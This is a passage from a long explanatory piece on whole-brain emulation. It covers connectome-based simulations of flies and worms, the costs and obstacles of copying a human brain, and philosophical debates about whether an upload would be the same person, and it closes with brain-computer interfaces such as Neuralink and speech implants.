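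The other reading is that researchers chose tests that wiring was likely to pass. Feeding and grooming are reflexes, with short paths from a sense organ to a muscle. Brains also vary little from one fly to the next, and Mineault notes that wiring drives function in flies, whereas learning drives much of it in the mammalian cortex. The questions were mostly yes-or-no, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Randi and colleagues tested whether wiring predicted the size of each response across most pairs of neurons in the worm's head. It predicted them poorly, although biologists had mapped the worm's wiring almost four decades earlier.

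The two sets of results are compatible. In both animals, the wiring roughly predicts which neurons will respond but poorly predicts how much. Rough predictions are often enough for a fly's reflexes. An upload would need more precision, because people's brains share the same general plan and the differences between their memories presumably lie in finer details.

Flies would be good animals for testing this. Researchers could train some flies to avoid one smell and some to avoid another, map their brains, and ask modellers who don't know how each fly was trained to work it out by running simulations built from the maps. No whole-brain model has passed such a test. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend related work, collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals to find out which details an emulation needs before anyone pays to scan a larger brain.

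## What copying a human brain would require

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's and about 30 million times the volume. Copying one would take much the same steps as simulating the fly's, from preserving the brain to running the model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so some of the work may remain undone because few people have attempted it rather than because it is difficult.

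### Preserving the brain

Imaging a whole brain finely enough to show its synapses destroys it, so a copy can include only what survives in a dead brain. Long-term memories apparently don't depend on continuous electrical activity, so losing that activity wouldn't by itself erase them. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation until the brain's electrical activity ceases. According to the review *Structural brain preservation*, this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Some avalanche survivors have also kept their memories after long periods without blood flow to the brain. Short-term memories are less likely to survive, so a copy might lack memories of the person's last minutes or hours.

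These cases show that a brain can stop and restart, but not that a map of it is enough to copy it. A cooled patient's brain keeps all its molecules, while a map records only what the microscope can detect.

In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, an American non-profit, awarded a prize to a team that had preserved a whole pig's brain with its synapses visibly intact. The team pumped a chemical fixative through the blood vessels and then cooled the brain to about −135°C. Preservation is probably the step closest to working on humans. But the fixative works best if it arrives before the blood supply fails, and someone who dies at home may have been dead for hours before anyone can start.

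### Imaging it

Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 electron microscopes, running in parallel, could image a human brain in ten years. An advanced machine costs $0.5 million to $10 million, so the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion. Nowinski, in *From the synaptome to the connectome*, quotes 17 million years for imaging a human brain by the method used for the fly's brain. The estimate of 30,000 microscopes assumes less than a fiftieth of that time, or 300,000 machine-years.

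Nowinski hopes that X-rays from synchrotrons, which are large particle accelerators, will cut the time to a few years or less. The SYNAPSE collaboration in Asia has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, and at that speed a whole brain would take a little over two years. But SYNAPSE works at a resolution of 300 nanometres, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. Its images would show where cells are and where the long nerve fibres run, but not which cells connect. Other researchers have resolved single synapses with X-rays, but only in small samples.

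A cheaper alternative is to enlarge the brain tissue. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells in water, until an ordinary light microscope can show details otherwise too small to see. One team expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and traced its neurons at a resolution of roughly 20 nanometres. Their microscope was far cheaper than the fastest electron microscopes but slower, recording 17 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second compared with an average of 100 to 200 million. The method can also label particular proteins, including those at electrical junctions, which electron microscopes mostly miss. Nobody has tried it on anything close to the size of a human brain, where uneven swelling could distort the map.

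The raw images would take up zettabytes, but software can already compress such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing. Nowinski estimates that the finished map, including the course of every branch, would take up between 8.5 and 1,569 petabytes. He says this is more than today's most powerful supercomputers can store, though large commercial data centres hold several exabytes, which would be enough.

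### Tracing and checking the cells

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, including preparation, imaging and checking. Recent work on larval zebrafish has brought this down to about $100. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall to $1 per neuron to bring the total to $86 billion.

Human neurons will probably cost more to map than zebrafish neurons, because they are larger and have more complex branches. If each section is 20 nanometres thick, one millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images, and a single tracing mistake can attach the rest of the axon to the wrong cell. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that Google and Harvard mapped, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At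 that rate, correcting a whole brain would take about 150 million person-years.

Software is improving quickly. In 2025 Michał Januszewski and colleagues introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that sped up checking 84-fold on high-quality images. The same improvement on human tissue would reduce the work to about 1.8 million person-years, which is still far too much. Another improvement of that size would reduce it to about 21,000.

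Researchers are also trying to give each neuron its own combination of proteins, as a barcode, so that software can match two pieces of a cell even if the section between them is missing. The cells have to make these proteins themselves, so someone would have to deliver the genes for them to nearly every neuron while the person was alive. In animals, one of the better viruses for delivering genes reaches 5 to 20% of the brain's cells when injected into the blood.

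### Why recording is harder than mapping

Researchers could record the living brain to estimate the numbers missing from a map, but no method has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual pulses.

| Brain | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|
| Worm | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80% |
| Mouse | About 1 million of 70 million |
| Human | Roughly 100 of 86 billion, with one high-density probe |

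The animal figures come mostly from calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when active. It usually takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, too few to show every pulse. It also requires genetic engineering, and brain tissue scatters light so strongly that even the best microscopes can resolve individual cells only a little over a millimetre deep. Electrodes can record single pulses, but only from nearby cells, and inserting enough of them to cover a human brain would wreck it. Functional MRI covers the whole brain without surgery, but it measures blood oxygen, which takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image.

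The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years, and faster since optical methods arrived. Getting from a million neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain takes more than 16 doublings, or about 80 years at the older pace. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will stop the trend well before then, and they expect that complete recordings of a human brain at this level will never be possible. Mapping has no such limit because a preserved brain doesn't change, so people can take the time to build more microscopes.

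One proposal is to train a model on data from small animals to predict how a cell behaves from how it looks, then apply the model to a map of a human brain. Some evidence suggests this could work. In 2021 a team recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength.

But a rule learned from fish or mice might fail in people, and nobody could check it against a recording of a whole human brain. Researchers could partly check it using tissue that surgeons remove from patients, since the tissue can be kept alive for a while and its neurons measured one by one.

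### Running the result

For a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needed for two kinds of model. One treats each neuron as a single point, and the other divides it into five electrical compartments. If a human neuron needs as much computing as a mouse neuron, a human brain running in real time would need the following number of Nvidia B200 chips, each with 180 gigabytes of memory:

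| | Per neuron | Whole human brain | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s | 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 12 to 150 |
| Memory | 15 to 30 kilobytes | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes | 7,000 to 14,000 |

A cluster with enough memory would therefore, in theory, have about 100 to 600 times the speed it needed. In practice, its chips would spend much of their time waiting for data, because a neuron on one chip sends signals to cells on many others and a typical simulation updates the whole model every tenth of a millisecond. Over the past two decades, the peak speed of chips has grown 3-fold every two years, the rate at which they can read memory 1.6-fold, and the rate at which they can exchange data 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, these rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

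Programmers can greatly reduce the computation by updating a synapse only when a pulse arrives, because most neurons are silent most of the time. The computer still has to store the state of every synapse. Both of these models also leave out lasting changes at synapses, so a person emulated this way couldn't form new long-term memories.

Two teams have already run simulations with about as many neurons as the human brain or the cerebellum, the part of the brain with the most neurons. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K supercomputer, which took almost ten minutes to simulate one second of activity. The model reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and certain cells fired at rates similar to those in animals.

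Lu and colleagues simulated a whole brain of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each 3-millimetre cube contained and how likely the cubes were to connect, then adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signal resembled a real person's. The correlation between the simulated and real signals was 0.75 across the cortex.

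Neither team had a human connectome, so they assigned individual connections at random, within limits set by anatomy. Lu's model has 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the estimate for the neocortex alone. Both models use simple integrate-and-fire neurons, much like those in the fly model. These simulations show that computers can handle the number of cells, but the models don't contain any person's memories, because the scans used to build them can't show which neuron connects to which.

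### Digital twins

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched a privately funded project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person. In the first experiments, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner locates their brain activity to about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors time it to about a millisecond.

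The model is meant to predict how a human brain will respond to a sight, a task or a treatment. Like the digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex, it is a simulation rather than an emulation, because it learns from recordings, not from wiring. The team is training it on recordings from many people, so it isn't a copy of any one person's brain either.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes the more ambitious hypothesis that a model required to match where activity occurs, when it occurs and what the person does may infer finer details than the scans show, rivalling what electrodes inside the brain could record. This may be true for general patterns, and researchers could test it on patients who already have electrodes. It is much less likely for individual synapses, because a cubic millimetre of brain contains tens of thousands of neurons,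 and a huge number of different wirings could produce the same signal.

Other digital twins do represent individuals, but very coarsely. 张 (2026), in *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, reports that an international team built a twin for each of 6,986 people in 16 countries. Each twin consists of 90 connected brain regions, with settings adjusted to match that person's resting brain scan. On average, a region represents almost a billion neurons. The team used the twins to compare healthy people with dementia patients, which doesn't require reproducing anyone's memories. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses the term for something far more demanding that nobody has built, a recreation of a single brain that can still learn and adapt as the original does.

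### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including specialists in how the brain stores memories. Of these, 70.5% agreed that the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses mainly maintain long-term memories. Respondents disagreed about which physical features matter and how small those features are. The median respondent gave a probability of about 40% that someone could extract any long-term memories from a static map of a brain's structure, and about the same for making an emulation from a preserved brain. Specialists and non-specialists gave similar answers.

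The 70.5% and the 40% are compatible, because someone can believe that synapses store memories and still doubt that a microscope will capture their strengths accurately enough, or that anyone will learn to read them. The people who ran the survey also have a stake in the subject. Emil Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research on preservation, and Gizmodo notes that Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book about it. Neuroscientists who find the idea silly may have been less likely to reply. Even so, 40% is much higher than one would expect if neuroscientists regarded uploading as fantasy.

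A practical test would be more convincing than a poll. Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025) describes a prize for anyone who can identify one nontrivial memory by looking at all the synaptic connections in an animal's brain. The prize was still on offer in December 2025.

Forecasts of when uploading will be possible differ by almost a century. In 2005 Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative estimate. He expected computing and scanning to keep improving exponentially, and tiny robots in the bloodstream to record the brain from inside. The closest technology to these robots is "neural dust", sensors powered by ultrasound, but even the 50-micrometre versions that engineers hope to make would be larger than most neurons' cell bodies. Researchers have so far used such sensors mainly in the nerves and muscles of rodents. Uploading in the 2030s therefore looks very unlikely.

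The median neuroscientist in the survey expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Some sceptics would put human emulation later or rule it out, because they think that the necessary details go well beyond synapses or that nobody will be able to verify the result.

The case for an earlier date depends mostly on AI. The cost per traced neuron fell about 165-fold in four decades, and at that average pace it would take about 35 years to fall another hundredfold, to $1. Better software could make the cost fall much faster, since checking is now the largest expense in mammals and PATHFINDER shows how quickly checking can improve. AI may also help design better microscopes, but people would still have to build thousands of them. Even if an AI could trace a whole brain in a day, it would take results from living animals to establish which details the scan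 had to include.

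## Whether an uploaded copy would be the same person

If engineers built a perfect, conscious emulation of a woman's brain, it would remember her childhood, love her children and answer to her name. One could still ask whether she had survived or a new person had replaced her.

When someone moves a file from one drive to another, the computer writes a copy on the new drive and then deletes the original. If it skips the deletion, there are two files. Thinking of the mind as software makes survival look as easy as moving a file. But people don't care which file is the original, because both are equally useful, while a woman about to have her brain scanned would care a great deal whether she or a copy of her survived.

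"The same" has two meanings. Two new copies of a novel are qualitatively identical because they have the same features, but numerically distinct because there are two of them. A perfect upload would have the same mental features as the original person. The dispute is about whether it would be numerically identical to her.

### Three ways to upload Dave

Chalmers explores the question using a hypothetical man called Dave. In destructive uploading, technicians slice and scan Dave's brain and run the resulting emulation. In nondestructive uploading, they get the same information without harming Dave, using a scanner that nobody yet knows how to build. There are then two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. In gradual uploading, artificial devices replace Dave's neurons one at a time, as in Chalmers's argument about consciousness.

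Whether Dave survives depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On biological theories, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. On psychological theories, a person lasts as long as the right kind of mental continuity does, with later memories, intentions and character growing out of earlier ones. Some psychological theorists add that the same brain must support this continuity. Others allow the continuity to have any cause but rule out branching, so that nobody can turn into two people. On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. The British philosopher Derek Parfit favoured the no-branching theory of identity, but argued that identity isn't what matters.

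| View | Destructive | Nondestructive | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dave dies | Dave is BioDave | Dave can survive if the rest of his body stays alive |
| Psychological, same brain required | Dave dies | Dave is BioDave | Dave survives if the brain with new parts is still the same brain |
| Psychological, no branching | Dave is DigiDave | Dave is neither | Dave survives |
| Closest continuer | Dave is DigiDave | Dave is BioDave | Dave survives |
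| Parfit on what matters | DigiDave has it | Both have it | The final Dave has it |

In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. The survey had no question about uploading, but it included a similar case that Parfit made famous. In the case, as retold in *Thought experiment 12* (Edmonds, 2025), a machine scans a traveller's brain and body and sends the information to another place, where a second machine builds an exact duplicate from new matter. The original body doesn't survive. 38% of the philosophers leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death.

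### When the original is still there

After a nondestructive upload, most people would say that BioDave, the biological original, is Dave. He has Dave's body, and it seems natural that he should keep Dave's house and friends. Chalmers bases an argument for pessimism on this reaction. If DigiDave, the uploaded version, is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. On this argument, destructive uploading kills Dave and leaves a copy.

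Pigliucci draws the same conclusion with less hesitation. He argues that if the two procedures differ only in that one destroys the original, then destructive uploading is suicide, or murder if someone else arranges it. John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, objects that Pigliucci ignores gradual uploading, the procedure Chalmers was most hopeful about.

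The American philosopher Susan Schneider illustrates the problem with Robert Sawyer's science-fiction novel *Mindscan* in an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* (2019), published in Nautilus. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but seconds later a doctor tells him that he can come out, and he finds that he is still in the body with the tumour. The android also remembers going into the scanner and believes that it is Jake.

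Schneider argues against patternism, the view that two beings with the same computational configuration are the same person. Patternism implies that the android and the man with the tumour are both Jake, although they are plainly two people. A patternist could add that a person must also follow an unbroken path through space and time. Only the man who walks out of the scanner does that, so this requirement correctly identifies him as Jake, but it also means nobody can survive uploading by scan.

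Closest-continuer theorists reply to Chalmers that BioDave's death does make a difference, because DigiDave is then the best remaining candidate. But then Dave's survival depends on events elsewhere. Suppose technicians switch on DigiDave on Monday and BioDave dies in a road accident on Tuesday. It would be odd if DigiDave became Dave at the moment of the crash, when nothing in the computer had changed.

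The philosopher Eric Olson points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that, under the no-branching theory, a harmless scan would end Dave's life if somebody used it to make an upload, because two people would then be continuous with him. Parfit asked about such cases, "how can a double success be a failure?" If Martians were secretly scanning Olson and running the copy, he could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence, and a new person would finish the sentence without noticing anything.

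Michael Cerullo proposed in 2015 that identity can branch, so that an uploaded person, Dave, continues as both BioDave and DigiDave. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) recommends this view and treats the two as equal descendants of the original Dave. In a later article for Carboncopies, Keith Wiley applies it even to someone who stays awake during the scan, the case in which it is most tempting to think that the stream of consciousness remains in the body.

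The objection to branching identity is logical. If the biological Dave (BioDave) catches a cold and his uploaded copy (DigiDave) doesn't, they are not the same thing, so they can't both be numerically identical to Dave. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, considers this the basic problem with any theory that allows two future people to both be the same person as someone today.

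Optimists can avoid the contradiction by saying that Dave survives as both men without being identical to either, which Chalmers considers their best reply. The American philosopher David Lewis suggested instead that there were two people all along. Olson compares them to two railway lines that share a track before diverging. Lewis's view is consistent, but it means that the number of people lying in the scanner depends on how many copies technicians will make later.

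The duplication problem is a good argument against simple patternism. It doesn't rule out survival by splitting, though someone who accepts splitting has to give up the ordinary assumption that a person has at most one future.

### Whether a person can travel as information

Olson thinks duplication is only a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that people are material things. A material thing can replace all its matter gradually, as human bodies largely do, but not all at once. Nor can a material thing, such as a shoe or a dog, be sent by telegraph. If Dave is an organism, or just a brain, he stays on the operating table, whole or in slices, and only information about him goes to the computer.

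In *Killed by Bad Philosophy* (2010), the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth imagines people in 2110 looking back on a generation that died because it couldn't accept that humans are physical machines. But Olson accepts that people are entirely physical, and that is why he thinks they can't be uploaded.

An optimist can reply that a person is not a material thing. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts for years although the water is always new. Jonah Goldwater's *Uploads, Faxes, and You* argues that uploading is possible only on a view like this, in which a mind is an abstract object and a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. Wiley and Koene welcome the comparison, since people readily say that two copies of a book are the same book. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, more cautiously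 thinks that uploading would lose the particular instance but preserve the type, and that this trade-off might be worthwhile.

Olson objects that patterns don't do anything. When someone rearranges a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs stop forming one pattern and start forming another, but the square itself doesn't become round. Dave changes when he falls asleep and wakes up, so he can't be a pattern. One could reply that Dave is more like a running program, which changes from moment to moment. But two laptops running the same program carry out two separate runs, and the optimist would still have to explain which run was Dave.

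In 2012, Joseph Corabi and Schneider argued that a person would have to jump from the brain to the computer without passing through the space between, a motion they called "oddly discontinuous". They also argued that uploading would leave a gap in the person's existence, which no material thing can have, though Olson says he can't understand their argument for this.

Wiley and Koene answer that even gradual uploading involves jumps. A device can't occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces, so each neuron's function moves by about 10 to 100 micrometres. With 86 billion neurons, even the smaller figure adds up to 860 kilometres, but that sum is misleading, because if a thousand people each move one metre along a bench, nobody has travelled a kilometre. Their better point is that if a jump of 10 micrometres is harmless, it is hard to name a distance at which jumps become fatal. This weakens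 Corabi and Schneider's argument about motion but not Olson's, which is about matter rather than distance.

### One neuron at a time

In his argument for optimism, Chalmers imagines a patient, Dave, whose surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month with silicon circuits that work exactly as the old tissue did. After one month he is surely still Dave. If he is also the same person at the end of every later month as at the beginning, then after 100 months he is still Dave, with a brain made entirely of silicon.

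A pessimist could say that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave gradually ceases to exist over the 100 months. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so the same reasoning would suggest that we all gradually cease to exist in ordinary life. He also supposes that Dave stays awake throughout, with a single unbroken stream of consciousness, and regards this as extremely strong evidence that the person at the end is still Dave.

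Surgeons could then speed up the process. If Dave can survive a replacement that takes years, he can presumably survive one that takes hours, or even seconds. It is hard to see why replacing everything at once should be different, and doing so would be very close to destructive uploading.

Wiley and Koene argue against preferring gradual replacement to scanning and copying. They assume that every procedure produces the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. On that assumption, slow replacement differs from instant replacement only in speed, and instant replacement differs from scanning and copying only in how far away the new brain is. "Slow" is also relative, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. They see no reason why survival should depend on speed or distance, and conclude that people should either accept both procedures as survival, as they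 do themselves, or reject both.

Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. A car whose owner replaces its parts over twenty years is still the same car. If mechanics threw away every part overnight and built the same model from new ones, the owner would have a different car. Weber attributes the difference to immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states produce its later ones.

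He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts. A new part needs three units of time to settle in, after which it counts as an old part. If someone replaces *r* parts per unit of time, then 3*r* parts are still new at any moment once the process is under way, and old parts make up

$$100 - 3r$$

per cent of the object. At one replacement per unit of time, old parts do 97% of the work of producing the object's next state. At five they do 85%, and at ten they do 70%. If someone replaces all 100 parts at once, old parts do none of it, and Weber concludes that the old object has gone and a new one has taken its place.

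Nobody can say exactly where the line falls, but Weber points out that the same is true of heaps and cars. His model shows how speed could matter, but it is less clear that it should matter for Dave, because from the first moment the new circuits do exactly what the neurons did, and the settling-in time is an assumption. The argument also works best if the silicon stays inside Dave's skull. In some versions of gradual uploading, the devices send signals by radio to a computer that does the processing, and it is doubtful whether that computer is still the same brain.

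Of the three procedures, gradual uploading has the best chance of preserving Dave, since every view in the table allows him to survive it under some conditions. Corabi and Schneider are pessimistic about it because they think it raises the same problems as instant uploading. Gradual uploading is also the least helpful to anyone alive now, because mapping a whole brain still means destroying it.

### Whether survival is what matters

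Parfit thought people are wrong to care whether a future person will strictly be them. Weir explains this view by comparing people to nations. Historians can know everything about the people, laws and territory of England before and after 1066 and still have no answer to whether it was the same nation, because that depends on how much continuity one demands. On Parfit's view, someone who knew every way in which DigiDave continued Dave's mental life would likewise have nothing further to discover about whether DigiDave was Dave. Dave can still reasonably care whether someone in the future will remember his life and carry out his plans.

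Weir sees a dilemma for people who hope to upload themselves. Their wish to avoid death assumes that their own future existence matters a great deal. But they think uploading would work because a person is nothing more than certain continuities, and if Parfit is right, that view implies that one's own future existence doesn't matter in the way people suppose. If identity is instead some deeper fact, such as having an indivisible soul, the wish to survive makes sense, but there is no obvious reason to expect the soul to transfer with the data.

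The philosopher Ernest Sosa had already suggested that someone who learns that survival is just a kind of continuity could start valuing that continuity. He compared this to someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces. That person should keep loving cubes and start valuing solids with six square faces. Weir answers with the example of a man who values amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness. When the man learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he has good reason to value it less.

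The right comparison depends on why people value their own survival. If they value it because they believe in something like a soul, Weir is right. But many people who have no such belief still take care to stay alive, so his dilemma probably weakens the case for uploading but doesn't defeat it.

Olson offers a test of what people care about. Kidnappers are going to upload Dave without harming him and then torture either the original (BioDave) or the upload (DigiDave), and they let Dave choose which. Olson would choose DigiDave without hesitation, even if he were completely selfish, and he suspects most people would too. If uploading preserved what matters, Dave should have no preference. However, DigiDave would remember making that choice and wish he had made the other one. Olson admits that his reaction may be mistaken.

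### Why neither the analogy nor a test would settle it

Proving that the brain is a computer would not settle what Dave should do. If he is the computer, he dies with his brain. If he is the program, he exists wherever it runs. If he is one particular run of the program, his survival depends on whether a run can stop on one machine and continue on another. Schneider makes a similar point in The Humanist's *Mind & Self in the Transhumanist Age*, saying that even if her brain is running a program, "that would not make me the program".

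The same disagreements would arise if brains didn't compute at all. Parfit's teletransporter produces a living body with an ordinary brain, and philosophers still disagree about whether that person is the traveller. Claim (d), that the level of description that determines the brain's behaviour also determines personal identity, therefore needs a separate argument. A perfect twin would match the original at that level but seem to be a different person, which counts against the claim unless one accepts that a person is a pattern that can exist in two places.

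Medical cases don't decide the matter either. Some people say that a copy can't be the same person because scanning interrupts the stream of consciousness. Wiley (2019) answers that people already treat a patient as the same person after a heart operation that stops the brain's electrical activity. This is a good answer to the argument about interruption, but the patient wakes with the same brain, so a biological theorist can accept the answer and still think that an upload is somebody else.

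Testing DigiDave would only show how well the copying had worked. If he knows where Dave hid a spare key, the scan captured that memory, but he would know it whether he was Dave or a new person with Dave's memories. His sincere belief that he is Dave doesn't show that he is, because BioDave would have the same belief. Wiley and Koene argue that no physical measurement of the new brain could reveal a difference in identity either, and conclude that it is simpler to assume there isn't one. But physically identical things can have different histories. As Olson notes, a replica of the Rosetta Stone could match the original atom for atom, and it still wouldn't be the stone that someone carved in the second century BC.

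With the stone, a record of where each object came from would settle which was the original, but people with a complete record of an upload could still disagree about whether it was the same person. Olson imagines that two societies each own a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died in 1951. The British society wants to question a replica, because it thinks Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants to bring the man himself back to life to attract visitors. Both would load the same data into the same kind of computer, and neither could do anything differently to make sure it got the one it wanted.

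## Whether people will merge with machines

Merging with machines seems to avoid the hardest question about uploading, because the living brain stays in the skull and engineers connect machines to it. But people who predict a merger mean quite different things by the term.

In the most ambitious version of this merger, Kurzweil predicts that tiny robots will enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and connect the neocortex to computers in the cloud. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, he expects people to become a mix of natural and cybernetic intelligence, and human intelligence to grow as much as a millionfold by 2045.

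Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain implants. His reason, quoted in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), was that people have "a bandwidth problem". He said in 2018 that fingers are too slow and that a faster interface would let people be "symbiotic with AI". His recent statements often focus more on medical uses. *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he presented the company's two main products as treatments for paralysis and blindness.

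Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that people have already begun to merge with machines, because phones and social media feeds steer what they do and feel. He wrote that the merge could involve plugging electrodes into our brains, or that we might all become close friends with a chatbot. He called a merge probably the best case, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and he would rather have everyone on one team. Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, whose long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence", according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that investors, including OpenAI, put about $250 million into the company.

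### Weak and strong merger

The prediction that people will merge with machines can mean two very different things. In a weak merger, people rely on tools and assistants, such as a chatbot they treat as a friend, so heavily that these become part of how they think. In a strong merger, a brain and a machine form a single thinking system, as when a neocortex is connected to the cloud.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended weak merger in 1998 by arguing that a person's mind can extend beyond the skull. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, while Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook, because he always carries it, trusts it and acts on it just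 as Inga acts on her memory.

Critics reply that a tool can help someone think without being part of her mind. Whoever is right, this kind of merger is about as old as writing and doesn't require the brain to be a computer.

Advocates sometimes switch between the two meanings of merging. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil answers a question about merging our brains with AI by pointing out that people have already put language into machines, which he calls "a way of us expanding who we are". That may be true of humanity's achievements, but by this standard someone who had never used a computer would already be merging with one. Putting language into machines is also not evidence for the predicted robots in the capillaries.

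### What strong merger needs

Two laptops can share work because engineers agreed in advance on cables, voltages and data formats. Even if the brain is a computer, engineers did not design it to connect to other computers. Strong merger needs a signal format that the brain and the machine can both use, enough bandwidth (the amount of information a link can carry each second), safe access to a great many neurons, and a brain that can use the signals it receives.

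The format is less of a problem for reading from a brain than for writing into it. Surgeons place electrodes next to neurons to record their pulses while the patient tries to make certain movements or say certain sentences. A program learns which patterns of pulses go with which attempts, and can then infer from the pulses what the patient is trying to do. The program does most of the adapting, and it can ignore any cell it can't interpret.

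To write information into the brain, a device passes small currents through the electrodes. The current usually excites whatever neurons are close to the tip, including ones that would not normally fire together. Either engineers must know which pattern of stimulation produces which experience, or the brain must learn what the new signals mean.

### Reading from the brain in late 2026

Neuralink has put implants in more than 30 people since January 2024, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). In November 2026 the FDA, the American regulator, allowed it to begin a larger trial of safety and effectiveness in people severely paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. More than 10,000 people are on Neuralink's waiting list, but the company is behind its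 own schedule. It told investors that it planned to have 38 users by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a page kept by enthusiasts. It had 19 at the end of 2025.

Each of these implants has 1,024 electrodes, though not all of them work. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that Musk nevertheless expected users to beat the record for controlling a computer by orders of magnitude within years. In 2017, the best of three patients in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so someone who correctly clicks one of 1,024 equally likely squares every second transmits 10 bits per second. Able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). As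 of January 2026, the best Neuralink user on ElonX's list had reached 10.39. This is a wonderful result for someone who can't move his hands, but it is less than three times the 2017 figure.

Speech implants record from the part of the cortex that controls the mouth and throat. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS had produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use. About one word in 17 was wrong, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out that the company has not said what kind of task the participant was doing or how stable the results are.

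A team at the University of California, Davis has better evidence of everyday usefulness. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who has used his implant independently for more than 3,800 hours over about two years and works full time with it. In September 2026 another company, Paradromics, announced that its first participant had chosen her own words in a live phone call with her grandchildren.

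Implants can also decode attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. One of two participants in a 2026 study typed 22 words a minute this way. That is close to the average texting speed of able-bodied people of the same age, which Smithsonian Magazine gives as 27 words a minute.

### Writing into the brain

The cochlear implant is the most successful device for sending information to the brain. It stimulates the auditory nerve with a couple of dozen electrodes at most. More than a million people have received one, and many can follow speech, usually after months of practice. The brain's own hearing system interprets the signals, so engineers can build the implant without knowing how the cortex represents a word.

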